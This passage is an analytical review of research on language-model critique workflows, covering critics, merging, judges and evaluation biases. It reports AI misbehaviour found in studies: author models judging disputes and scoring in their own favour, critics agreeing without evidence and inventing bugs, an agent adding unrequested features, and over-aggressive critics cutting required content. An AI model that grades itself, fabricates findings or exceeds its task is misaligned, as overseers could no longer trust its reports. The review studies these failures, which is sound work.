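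Only models scored the designs. The three evaluators agreed well about the merged designs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of up to 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For the top arrangements, alpha was as low as 0.42. The evaluators could recognise a bad design, but they were much less reliable at telling a good one from a slightly better one, which is what ranking the top arrangements requires. Model evaluators also have biases that averaging their scores may not remove.

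### Rewriting and patching

The experiment included two hostile critics, which produced very different results. One could only accept or reject the design. When it rejected a draft, Gemini added paragraphs about security or error handling without changing the architecture. Gemini then compressed everything to fit, which made the document shorter. These designs scored below the single draft.

The prompt for the other critic described a principal architect with more than 25 years' experience and no patience for vague or textbook answers. This critic rejected designs for failings such as unexplained choices, weak plans for growth and ignored failure modes, and could make the author model rewrite a section. The author model's prompt instructed it to throw out its previous approach to any such section and treat the rejection as proof that the approach was wrong.

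Kanamarlapudi and K attribute the whole difference between these two arrangements to the critic's prompt, but their description doesn't support this, because the author model's revision prompt also changed. The rewrite arrangement also ran for up to five rounds, although its gains levelled off after two or three. In 75% of its runs the critic never accepted the design, so a workflow that waited for this critic's approval would usually have run until it reached its limit.

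It is also doubtful that new architecture produced the improvement. The paper's example of a rewrite demand is for specific timeout strategies, fallback procedures and settings for the five most likely failures. An author model could meet that demand by adding detail to the existing design. The largest reported gains were in scalability, security, API design, reliability and capacity estimation, but the scoring rubric has no qualities with these names. These five gains would raise an average over 12 qualities by 0.24, more than the 0.21 gap between the two hostile critics. The ranking may still be right, but the paper doesn't establish the explanation for it.

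Describing a critic model as an expert in its prompt does not reliably make its criticism more useful. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) compared human reviews of scientific work with reviews by Gemma, a Google model. Human reviewers gave guidance on how to revise at a rate of 0.44. Gemma's rate was 0.36 with an ordinary prompt and 0.31 with an expert prompt, although the expert prompt made its criticism more formally developed.

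Asking a model to rewrite a whole document also risks losing content. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises machine-learning papers. When asked to output a complete revised paper, the model tended to shorten it drastically, so the researchers had it write search-and-replace edits instead. Each edit contains an exact quote of a passage and its replacement, so the rest of the paper stays unchanged. The system also blocked edits to tables of results.

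The two approaches are compatible because the author model can redesign a faulty section from scratch while the workflow protects the other sections from accidental changes. In the order service, the model could replace the storage section and keep the payment section word for word, but it would still need to check that the two fit together, since the payment section may rely on the old database.

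### How necessary content disappears

The merged designs in Kanamarlapudi and K's experiment lost the most content. Gemini wrote three designs independently, and a merging call combined them, taking in about 25,000 tokens but writing only 4,200 to 5,200. In one order-processing run, the "dialectical" merge turned three designs of about 33,000 characters each into one of 20,420. In the same task, the plain merge replaced the section on error handling with a general one on security, scalability and resilience.

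Kanamarlapudi and K found a similar loss in an access-control task. A typical design for that task defined roles, policies and the rules they must obey. The merged version instead had a diagram of servers and message queues, which the researchers describe as a retreat to the level where all three drafts agreed. They conclude that merging is "fundamentally broken", but the merging calls they tested produced very short documents. The rubric-guided merge scored 0.57 higher than the plain one, so the merging instructions matter a great deal. A merge that started from one draft and added specific parts of the others might lose less.

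Critics can also cause necessary content to disappear. *TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026) tested a workflow in which DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote technical documents and two other models criticised them. The prompt for agnes-2.0-flash told it to play devil's advocate and challenge design decisions and over-engineering. The prompt for mimo-v2.5-pro called it a "proposal destroyer" and asked for situations that would cause crashes or lose data. The author model accepted or rejected each suggestion, and a judge ruled on the rejected ones. The process ran for two rounds.

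The researchers compared this full arrangement with a single draft and with one critic whose suggestions the author model adopted automatically. They ran each version five times on each of five tasks, for 75 runs in total. Two models scored the results out of 50. The full arrangement raised the main scorer's scores by 27.6% for a security audit, 20.8% for code and 15.6% for an architecture design. It made almost no difference to the review of a proposal (-0.8%) and lowered the score for a requirements analysis by 7.5%.

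In the requirements analysis, completeness fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. The devil's advocate suggested, for example, cutting a module for real-time sentiment analysis, which Zhou and colleagues consider necessary to the task. Documents shrank by an average of 17% over the rounds. When the researchers told this critic to look for missing requirements instead, the gap narrowed, but the arrangement still did worse than a single draft.

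Zhou and colleagues conclude that this kind of criticism helps when a draft contains too much and harms when the task requires full coverage. This is plausible, but only one of their tasks, the requirements analysis, represents the second case. A good security audit also has to cover everything important, yet its completeness rose by 1.6 points, as much as the requirements analysis lost. The difference may come from what the critics were looking for. A critic searching for crashes and attacks naturally adds to a security audit, while one that suspects every component of being over-engineered can easily cut something the customer asked for.

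The critics also read only the first 3,000 characters (roughly 500 words) of each document, so they could not know whether a later section explained why a component was there. An author model can protect required content by linking each part of the design to the requirement it serves, so that a critic proposing to cut the part must also address the requirement.

Letting the author model reject suggestions may have helped as well. A single critic whose suggestions were adopted automatically raised the average total from 23.8 to 24.7 but lowered feasibility from 6.0 to 5.6. The full arrangement raised the total to 26.2 and feasibility to 6.2. It also had a second critic and a second round, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from letting the author model reject suggestions. The full arrangement cost $0.117 per run, about seven times as much as a single draft.

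The judges ruled on 212 disputes. They upheld the author model's rejection in 58.0% of them, imposed a compromise in 26.9% and enforced the critic's suggestion in 15.1%. The role of judge rotated among the three models, so the judge was not always a third party, as Zhou and colleagues describe it. Mimo judged the dispute when DeepSeek rejected a suggestion from agnes, but DeepSeek itself was the judge when it rejected one from mimo. The paper doesn't break the verdicts down by judge, so the 58% includes an unknown number of cases in which the author model ruled in its own favour.

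The scorers were not independent either. DeepSeek, the main scorer, was also the author model, and mimo, the other scorer, was one of the critics. DeepSeek's scores showed an overall gain of 10.1%, while mimo's showed a gain of 2.7%, which was not statistically significant. DeepSeek may have scored the revisions higher because it had chosen which suggestions to accept. A preference for its own style would not by itself explain the larger figure, since it wrote both the drafts and the revisions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the true effect lies between the two figures, but both scorers took part in the workflow and could both be too generous.

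### Designs and proposals that people rated

Human ratings avoid the problem of models grading their own output, but they still need careful reading because studies differ in what people rated and who made the revisions.

In *CritiqueCrew*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that criticises interface designs inside Figma, a program for designing app screens and websites. The tool comments from the viewpoints of a user-experience designer, a product manager and an engineer, and a coordinator combines the comments. Professional designers made the revisions themselves, with 20 minutes for each design. Three senior designers then rated the results out of 7 without knowing which tool had been used.

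In the first study, 24 designers used both CritiqueCrew and an existing plugin that lists problems. Designs made with CritiqueCrew scored 5.22 on average, against 4.30 with the plugin. The researchers had planted roughly 16 problems in each design, and designers resolved an average of 9.58 with CritiqueCrew and 7.96 with the plugin. But the two tools differed in many respects, including how easily a designer could apply a suggestion.

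The second study, with 24 other designers, kept the interface the same and changed only the critic. One condition used a single GPT-4o call with the criteria for all three viewpoints in its prompt, and the other used a separate critic for each viewpoint. Separate critics led to higher ratings (5.77 against 5.02) and more resolved problems (11.08 against 9.92). This fits Kanamarlapudi and K's experiment, where specialist critics scored 0.06 above the same-model critic at less than half the cost.

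The separate critics also made more model calls, so some of their advantage could come from extra compute. A person who receives conflicting advice can weigh it against experience. When the product manager's critic wanted a prominent button in the brand's colour and the user-experience critic objected to its low contrast, the designer had to decide which mattered more. An author model might make that choice less well, or try to satisfy both critics.

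Among these human evaluations, the largest to test revisions by a model was by Zhao and colleagues. Their system scored each paper against a rubric, rewrote passages in response to the criticism and kept the best-scoring version as the basis for further edits. People who had a machine-learning PhD, or were working towards one, compared 364 revised papers with the originals. Three people judged each pair without knowing which version was the revision, and the majority preferred the revision for 287 papers (79%).

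These raters judged overall quality, but the system could change only the presentation. It couldn't run a new experiment or repair a weak method. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the model could have introduced subtle inaccuracies despite being told not to change the science. The 79% result therefore shows that criticism and revision can make a technical document more convincing to experts. In software design, a clearer description of a flawed architecture may help readers notice the flaw, but it may also make them more likely to accept it.

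Some revisions can be worse than the original even when revision improves answers on average. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a model revised answers to 50 queries using either written criticism from human experts or only their votes. The median rating rose from 7 to 8 with both kinds of feedback, but the original answer had the highest average rating for 18 queries. The answer revised using written criticism rated highest for 22, and the one revised using votes for 10. The two kinds of revision did not differ significantly in average quality.

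The best revisions based on written criticism had better structure and more relevant detail. But in one case the votes led the model to cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the version based on written criticism kept much of the irrelevant material. Specific comments can lead the author model to fix the points they mention and miss a fault in the answer as a whole. A workflow that keeps the original as a candidate can at least undo a bad revision, if its judge can recognise one.

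Research proposals are a harder test, because an idea can be clear and well supported without being new or important. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that generates hypotheses, criticises them using web search, ranks them in a tournament and revises them. The paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 (Nature Asia, 2026). Biomedical experts set 11 research goals and rated the system's proposals for them alongside proposals from two Gemini models and OpenAI's o1.

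Co-Scientist received the highest average ratings, 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Its average preference rank was 2.36, where 1 was best and 4 worst. The experts' preference was slight, since each of the four systems would have averaged 2.5 if ranked at random. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

It also compares a complete system with single models, so it cannot isolate the critics' contribution. The researchers report that, in tests on parts of the system, repeated revision substantially improved the hypotheses, and web search stopped the critic from passing ideas that seemed novel but were implausible. However, their main measure of progress over time was the system's own tournament rating.

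The system suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, and experts chose five for a first round of laboratory tests. Three of these inhibited the cancer cells, as did one of three further candidates that had no earlier laboratory evidence for this disease. These results show that some of the proposals had merit, but not that criticism improved them, because the researchers did not test drugs from an uncriticised list and people made the final selection.

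Criticism may improve the presentation of an idea more easily than the idea itself. *HLER* (2026) describes a system that writes economics papers with some human oversight. Over 12 completed runs, its reviewer model's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 as the drafts changed in response to its comments. Clarity gained 2.1 points and novelty only 0.3. Because the reviewer was scoring compliance with its own requests, the small gain in novelty is better evidence than the large gain in clarity. Zhou and colleagues found that novelty gained the most, but in their study the author model gave the scores.

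### Devil's advocates in human groups

Researchers studied assigned critics in human groups long before they could assign the role to a model. In *devil's advocacy*, someone is assigned to attack a proposed plan. In *dialectical inquiry*, people build a rival plan on opposing assumptions, and the group debates the two. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared both methods with ordinary consensus discussion in a laboratory study. Both led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was the best at bringing out sound assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily.

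In a meta-analysis of such experiments, Schwenk (1990) found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on unchallenged expert advice. So an objection can improve a decision even when the person raising it was assigned to object. This gives some support to prompts such as the one for Zhou and colleagues' devil's advocate. As far as anyone knows, models have no team morale to lose, so the drop in morale that Schweiger and colleagues found may not apply.

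Sincere dissent seems to work better still. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a sincere dissenter was better at stimulating thought in the rest of the group than any of three versions of a devil's advocate. In related work from the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. When listeners know that someone was told to disagree, they can treat the objections as a formality and feel that they have considered the other side.

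It is unclear whether language models have an equivalent of sincerity, but a rough parallel is the difference between a critic that reports the faults it finds and one that must object to whatever it reads. In Kanamarlapudi and K's experiment, the cross-family critic, which received an ordinary request for feedback, beat the hostile accept-or-reject critic by 0.175. But the hostile critic that demanded rewrites beat both, so the results don't favour either kind of critic.

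The way the author model's prompt describes the critic could also affect how the model responds to objections. If the prompt discloses that the critic was instructed to attack, the model may dismiss a sound objection as part of the exercise. Without that information, it may give a forced objection as much weight as a real one. Neither Kanamarlapudi and K nor Zhou and colleagues varied this description, although a test would require changing only that part of the prompt.

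## How objections are answered and closed

A workflow needs rules for who may answer a finding, what counts as an answer, when the author model may edit, and when the discussion stops. In the order service, the rules let the author model reply to the false finding about card numbers in the logs, whereas other rules would have made it edit the design without replying.

In *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the critics exchange no messages with each other or with the author model. Each critic accepts or rejects the answer, with reasons and a confidence score. A judge reads all the reviews and either accepts the answer or sends the author model one set of reasons and suggestions. The author model then revises, though it is prompted to keep its answer if it disagrees. The cycle repeats until the judge accepts or the rounds run out. The judge therefore rules on each objection before the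 author model can reply.

Wang and colleagues compared MARS with debate on school mathematics, general academic questions and graduate-level science. They used five older models, from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3.3 70B, and averaged three runs of 100 questions each. On the science questions, GPT-4o mini scored 48.3% with MARS and 47.5% with debate, a difference of two or three answers out of 300. MARS used 7,903 tokens per question, while debate used 17,083. Results for the other models were similar, so letting every model read every other model's answer roughly doubled token use with little or no gain in accuracy.

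MARS can also cause an author model to abandon a correct answer, which its designers call over-correction. When they gave the critics personas, such as an aggressive reviewer, accuracy fell for all five models on the science questions (by 1.3 to 4 points) and in mathematics, but rose for three of them on the general questions. Aggressive critics often objected to correct answers, which confused the judge.

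### Adversarial Review, step by step

In the Adversarial Review method that Qiu and Gill tested, the critics argue with each other but not with the author model. The paper calls the author model the "main agent", the critic the "reviewer" and the second critic the "critic". The algorithm works as follows:

1. The author model writes a version of the code or plan. Nobody edits this version while the critics discuss it.
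2. The critic reads the task and the frozen version, then writes a review.
3. The second critic reads the same material and the review. It checks whether each finding is real and whether the critic missed anything, and ends with "agree" or "disagree".
4. If it disagrees, the critic responds with a revised review and the second critic checks that. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five rounds.
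5. If the critic's first review contained no faults and the second critic agreed at once, the workflow accepts the version. Otherwise the author model edits it, and the new version goes back to step 2.

Freezing the work keeps both critics discussing the same text and stops the author model from acting on a finding that the second critic is about to refute. But the author model has no turn in the argument, so if the first critic raised the false claim about card numbers, only the second critic could reject it.

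The stopping rule is hard to meet because a critic rarely returns an empty list, even for a faultless design, as in the earlier 40-point example. Filtering by the second critic doesn't help, because the rule requires the critic's first, unfiltered review to be empty. Even if the critics argue and then conclude that there are no faults, the author model must produce another version, although it has nothing to fix. The workflow therefore needs a limit on versions as well as on rounds.

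### What it added on programming tasks

Qiu and Gill used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. LiveCodeBench contains programming-competition problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains real issues reported in open-source Python projects. Both count a solution as correct if it passes hidden tests. The table shows how many tasks each arrangement solved.

| Arrangement | LiveCodeBench, all 105 | LiveCodeBench, 57 hard tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 500 issues |
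|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 77% | 35 | 71.6% |
| Self-refinement | 77% | 35 | not tested |
| One critic | 77% | 36 | not tested |
| Two independent critics | 75% | 34 | not tested |
| MARS | 82% | 39 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review | 87% | 43 | 75.2% |

The paper gives MARS's score on LiveCodeBench as 82% in its results table but 85% in its text. Only the 82% is consistent with the five-point lead that Qiu and Gill claim for Adversarial Review.

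That lead is about five tasks. Even if Adversarial Review solved everything that MARS solved and five tasks more, a two-sided sign test would give *p* = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Its lead of about ten tasks over a single answer is harder to attribute to chance.

Qiu and Gill attribute the gain to the interaction between the two critics, but the arrangements also differed in how often the author model could revise. It revised once with one critic or two independent critics, and up to twice with MARS. In Adversarial Review, it kept revising until the critics approved a new version immediately. The scores rise in the same order, so extra revision could explain some or all of the gain. A fair test would allow as many rounds of revision with a single critic as with Adversarial Review.

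On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code followed the Adversarial Review procedure from written instructions, with no separate program to enforce it. Adversarial Review solved 18 more issues than a single attempt and 13 more than MARS, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens as a single attempt. The agent also had to write a plan and have the critics review it before changing any code, while the MARS critics saw only the finished change. Reviewing a plan may help regardless of the rules the critics follow.

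### Agreement without evidence

Adversarial Review did worse when the review itself was scored. SWE-PRBench compares a model's comments with those of human reviewers. The measure was F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. On 100 code changes, Adversarial Review scored 0.457, below a single critic (0.495), MARS (0.501) and two independent critics (0.503).

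Qiu and Gill looked at individual reviews to find out why. In one case, the first critic reported a real bug along with two or three tentative concerns. The second critic agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. The scoring model classed three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

In another case, the critic approved a change, but the second critic objected that it contained a bug, which the researchers confirmed by hand. The critic replied with a confident argument that cited no code, and the second critic dropped its objection. The final review did not mention the bug, although MARS caught it.

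Qiu and Gill call this *false consensus*, agreement between critics that the evidence does not support. It is hard to notice because it looks like independent confirmation. The rules made false consensus easy because the critics could end the discussion only by agreeing, and neither needed evidence to agree. Models also tend to concede to each other when they debate questions with known answers.

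The researchers then changed the prompts so that the second critic had to choose one of three verdicts:

- It agrees, and the critic keeps every finding unchanged.
- It disagrees and cites code that contradicts a finding. The critic must revise or drop the finding.
- It has a doubt but can't point to contradicting code. The critic must then cite code that confirms the finding, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding.

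With this rule, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the five scores. The critics' original prompt already called for line numbers or code snippets with each finding. The new rule extended this call for evidence to the argument about the findings, so a confident reply alone was no longer enough to settle it.

But Qiu and Gill tested the rule on the same 100 code changes whose failures they had studied to devise it. The score probably overstates how well the rule would work on new changes, and the lead over two independent critics is only 0.030. They did not use the rule in the SWE-bench Verified run, so the 75.2% does not measure its effect.

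The rule requires evidence only when the critics disagree, so a weak finding stays if the second critic agrees with it. Under the new prompt, the critic must also include any bug that the second critic adds. This would have kept the real bug in the second case, but it prevents the critic from contesting an invented one. Some of the improvement may have come from this instruction rather than from the evidence requirement.

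### Root causes and scope creep

Two repairs from SWE-bench Verified show how the same exchange can help or harm. One concerned Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. When charts share an axis, a program can hide the duplicate labels, but clearing a chart made its hidden labels reappear because a reset inside the library erased the label settings.

The single attempt and MARS both left the reset unchanged and added code elsewhere to restore the settings. Their patches were 45 and 50 lines long, and both failed the hidden tests. In Adversarial Review, the first critic initially made the same mistake, but the second critic caught it and the two quickly agreed. The author model then changed the reset itself, in about 20 lines, and its patch passed the tests.

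The other repair was to Astropy, a library for astronomers. The issue asked for an option to add header rows when writing tables in a certain text format. A single attempt did this in 24 lines and passed. In Adversarial Review, the first critic asked during discussion of the plan what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the second critic did not reject this as outside the request. The author model then added a new `read()` function and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed the hidden tests.

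Qiu and Gill judge that the issue required neither change. The critic's question was reasonable, because users may want to read back the tables they write. The mistake was to respond with an edit before anyone had established that there was a fault. Someone could have answered the question by writing a table and reading it back.

Under the general instructions, the author model was to fix only the issue described and not add features. However, the list of qualities for Adversarial Review's critics to assess did not include scope, whereas the MARS critics were asked about unrelated additions. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks scope. A simpler remedy might be a fourth verdict, "out of scope", for suggestions that should go to the user without the author model acting on them. Qiu and Gill have not tested either remedy in their experiments.

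### Settling a dispute with a test or a source

Running a program can settle a claim about what it does, regardless of how many critics agree. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search in which many AI agents looked for faults in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. The agents reported a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that would let an attacker decrypt messages by sending altered copies and watching the responses. All ten agents assigned to examine the claim confirmed it.

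A separate agent with a fresh context then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Two responses that would have differed if the flaw were real were identical, so the flaw did not exist. The other agents had all made the same false assumption about when the software recovers the real decryption key, so more discussion between them would probably not have exposed it. Agarwal afterwards required a test before reporting any security flaw.

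Tests can also be wrong. In another encryption library, a test meant to detect a leak detected its own computation instead and appeared to confirm the flaw. A person or a critic needs to check that a test measures the disputed behaviour.

The agents also unanimously rejected a real flaw in a colour-management library, arguing that an attacker would need to deliver at least 174 MB of data to trigger it. Agarwal overrode them, and an agent told to look for smaller triggers found one of 4.8 KB. The flaw later received an official vulnerability number. A workflow should therefore keep rejected findings on record so that new evidence can reopen them.

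These are case reports from one experienced operator, who changed the method as he went and did not test its parts separately. They show that a test can overturn a unanimous verdict, but not how much a mandatory test improves results on average. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with and without tools comes closest to a controlled experiment, but it doesn't separate the effect of running code from the effect of reading more code.

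An agent can often test a claim about a design even though there is no program to run. To settle the finding about double charges in the order service, for example, the agent could write a small simulation that crashes the worker after a payment, then count the charges.

Other disputes depend on what a document says, such as a standard or a payment provider's manual. Asking for a citation gives the other side something to check, but the models may all misread the cited text. Agarwal reports that three agents read the same specification and all got the byte order wrong, until an agent with a fresh context corrected them. In the C++ work, several agents confirmed a defect that was a deliberate decision, recorded only in a proposal's change log. A correct quotation from the standard would not have revealed the mistake. Qiu and Gill's experiment covered only citations of code inside the change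 under review, so it can't show how well asking for outside sources works.

### When the question is unclear

Some disagreements last because the models understand the task differently. *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) examined wrong answers and failures to agree in debates between two models, and attributed about 50% to misunderstandings of the prompt, 40% to ambiguous instructions and 10% to differences in format.

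One debate system checks for three signs of trouble: most models keep their answers without reaching agreement, most swap answers, or one model adopts another's answer with a very similar explanation. When any of these occurs, a specially trained GPT-4o model rewrites the question and the debate continues. If the models still disagree after five rounds, a formula chooses an answer based on how confident the models were in it and how consistently they held it.

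Pitre and colleagues tested the system three times on 100 questions from each of six question sets with known answers. With Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4o as debaters, accuracy averaged 75.5% across the sets with the rewriting step and 60% without it. After a rewrite, the models usually agreed within one or two rounds.

This comparison is controlled, but it may be better evidence about prompts than about settling disputes. The rewriting model receives only the original question, not the debate, so it can't address the point the models disagree on. It had also learned from rewrites that the researchers selected using correct answers to similar questions. The rewritten questions averaged 100 words instead of 30 and often included steps to follow. A single model might benefit from them just as much, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The situation resembles the writing task in which Huang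 and colleagues found that a better first prompt helped more than self-correction.

The method also assumes that each question has one right answer, which design tasks don't have. The equivalent for a design task is to ask the customer to clarify the requirements. The argument over the nightly backup arose partly because the author model assumed that permission for short outages also covered lost orders.

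### Ending the discussion

A fixed number of rounds ensures that the discussion ends but may leave the dispute unresolved. Adding rounds does not reliably help either. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a single review of documents with planted errors scored an F1 of 0.376, while several forms of repeated review scored between 0.263 and 0.303. Extra rounds found a few more errors but added false findings much faster. A later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reports that the second round increased false findings by 62%.

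If a workflow uses a second review, it may do better to start that review without the earlier conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that, in a test with Claude Opus 4.6 and planted errors, a second review in a fresh session beat one in the same session. The advantage of a fresh session for a single review is less certain. It seemed significant in the first of three runs, but *When Does a Second Model Help?* gives F1 scores of 28.6% and 27.1% across the runs, and the difference was not significant.

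Long exchanges also make it harder to track which objections are still open. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on code reviews of up to ten rounds, and most models' scores fell as the reviews went on. Some models reported faults again after the developer had fixed them, or stopped mentioning faults that were still there. Others accepted the developer's claims without checking the code. A workflow can avoid some of these errors by storing each finding and its status outside the conversation. It should mark a finding as fixed only after a critic has checked the new version.

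A workflow must distinguish a review that found no problems from one that was never completed. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a cancelled review could still count as completed. An empty list of objections from a critic that crashed would look like approval, so the workflow needs a record showing that the critic received the work and finished its review.

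Researchers have compared agreement and voting as ways to end a discussion, with mixed results. On legal questions, *L-MAD* (2026) found that requiring agreement generally worked better for models with 30 billion parameters or more, while voting worked better for models with about 8 billion. The smaller models tended to adopt the first or dominant argument even when it was wrong. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), voting did better overall on a reading test, but requiring agreement did better on questions whose answers were not in the text. Because several models had to agree in a row, one model's made-up answer was less likely to become the group's answer.

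When neither side can prove its case, upholding a disputed finding by default leads the author model to make unnecessary edits, while dropping it by default leaves real faults in place. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) avoids this choice by letting its judge rule that the critique is valid, the rebuttal is valid, or the dispute is unresolved.

Unresolved disputes can go to another model. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three current models labelled what had happened in 249 attempts at engineering programs. They disagreed about at least one label in 145 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra decided those cases. A person would be better when the dispute depends on something only a customer knows, such as how many lost orders their shop can tolerate. But if models disagree this often, passing every dispute to a person would create a lot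 of work.

*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) proposes choosing which cases to escalate by how the models disagree, based on whether their conclusions match and whether their reasons match. In content moderation, this method was better at identifying posts on which human annotators disagreed than measures of how much the models disagreed. The paper does not test whether the method improves decisions or saves reviewers time, and leaves that to future work. If the critics still disagree after seven rounds, Adversarial Review's instructions also tell the agent to ask the user, but the experiments stopped at five rounds and so did not test this step.

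## How a judge model decides, and when it is wrong

Workflows give judges three different jobs, and each permits different mistakes.

A judge that chooses between answers reads the question and two or more complete answers, sometimes with a transcript of a debate about them, and picks one. It can pick a worse answer, but it can't add a new fault to the one it picks. It also can't fix an answer, so if every answer is wrong, its choice is wrong too.

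A judge that rules on an objection reads one piece of work, a claim that the work has a particular fault, and a rebuttal. If it upholds a false objection, the author model makes a needless edit, and if it dismisses a real one, the fault stays. The judge doesn't look for faults that nobody raised. In the order service, it ruled correctly on both disputes, but the design still didn't cover declined cards.

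A judge that writes a synthesis, such as the chair of a council, can combine the correct parts of several answers into a new text. But it can also join parts that don't fit together, add a claim that appears in none of the answers, or drop necessary content, as Gemini did when it merged three designs. These errors are hard to count because a synthesis has no verdict to compare with a known answer, so most experiments test judges that choose between answers.

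### What a judge can add

Suppose two models answer a large set of questions. Both are right on 60% of them, exactly one is right on 20%, and both are wrong on the remaining 20%. A judge that picks one of the two answers can affect the result only where exactly one is right. If it picks the right side in a share *q* of those cases, the final accuracy is

0.60 + 0.20*q*

If the two models are equally good, each scores 70% alone, because each is right on half of the split cases. The judge improves on a single model only if *q* is above 0.5, the rate expected from a coin toss. A judge that is right in three quarters of the split cases raises accuracy to 75%, and a perfect one raises it to 80%, the highest accuracy possible for a judge limited to these answers.

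The judge must be more accurate when one model is stronger than the other. If the first model is right in 15 of the 20 points where they differ and the second in 5, they score 75% and 65% alone. The judge's *q* must then exceed 0.75 to improve on the first model. A judge with a *q* of 0.65 would improve on two equal models, but here it would do worse than the stronger model alone.

The models also have to differ often enough. Two copies of one model might both be right on 68% of questions, with exactly one right on 4%. Each copy still scores 70%, but even a perfect judge could only reach 72%.

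This calculation assumes that the judge chooses one of the answers it receives. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) states the assumption formally: when two advisers agree, the judge almost always gives their answer, and when they differ, it almost always picks one of theirs. A judge that may write its own answer can exceed the 80% limit by answering correctly when both models are wrong, but it can also reject a correct answer when both are right. If it did that on 5% of the questions where both models were right, it would lose 3 points, and it would have to correct 15% of the questions where both were wrong to make up the loss.

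The baseline for rulings on objections is a fixed rule, such as upholding every disputed finding. If 60% of the disputed findings are real, this rule is right 60% of the time without a judge. A judge that is right 55% of the time would do worse, unless upholding a false finding does more harm than dismissing a real one.

### Order, length and tone

Anything other than the quality of the answers that influences a verdict tends to lower *q*. Researchers measure such a bias by changing one irrelevant feature, such as which answer comes first, and counting how many verdicts change.

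Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of similar answers. When judging these pairs, Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all showed a strong position bias, and most favoured the answer shown first. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded them with repetition.

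A judge may also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt again. To account for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the alteration. Their judges included two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B.

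Swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the 2026 models, compared with 37 and 21 for the older ones. The 2026 models therefore show almost no position bias, at least when they compare two answers and explain their verdict.

Position bias also occurs in cheaper substitutes for language-model judges. The same researchers tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text. At the median, the 2026 language models cost 37 times as much per judgment. All eight decision models had a position bias even though every prompt told the judge to ignore the order of the answers, so an instruction is not a dependable remedy. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the bias, because each answer appears once in each place. This doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between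 -0.2 and +3.8 points. If a judge only names a winner, a workflow can ask in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie.

Recent judge models tend to penalize length. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five 2026 models marked them down, often choosing the worse answer when the better one was padded. This is not clearly a mistake, because both answers in this test were correct and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, an advantage that padding may have removed.

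*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias varies by model family, so a correction tuned to one developer's judge may not suit another's. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of answers about images were even more vulnerable to length than to order. A workflow can reduce the problem by giving both sides the same word limit.

Tone remains a serious problem. Lukassen and colleagues tested models on answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and on answers with an invented citation added. Both changes affected the 2026 models at least as much as the older ones. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

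These figures may overstate the bias, because an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear, and a judge may have good reason to distrust an invented citation. A panel of judges would not help much, since the same rewrites misled almost all the judges. A workflow could have another model restate each answer in neutral language before it is judged, though that model might also change the content. Lukassen and colleagues did not test this approach.

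The researchers' test of claimed majorities is relevant to any judge that sees how many critics support a finding. They added a sentence saying that most people preferred the worse answer. None of the 2026 language models met their criterion for bias, which was clear evidence of more than 5 changed verdicts in 100. But two decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while Qwen itself changed 6. A workflow that uses a decision model to save money should therefore hide from it how many critics support each finding.

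*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures bias only on verdicts that were correct before the alteration, since changing a wrong verdict may correct it. Every change it counts therefore turns a correct verdict into an incorrect one, which makes the result easier to relate to *q*.

### Preference for their own answers

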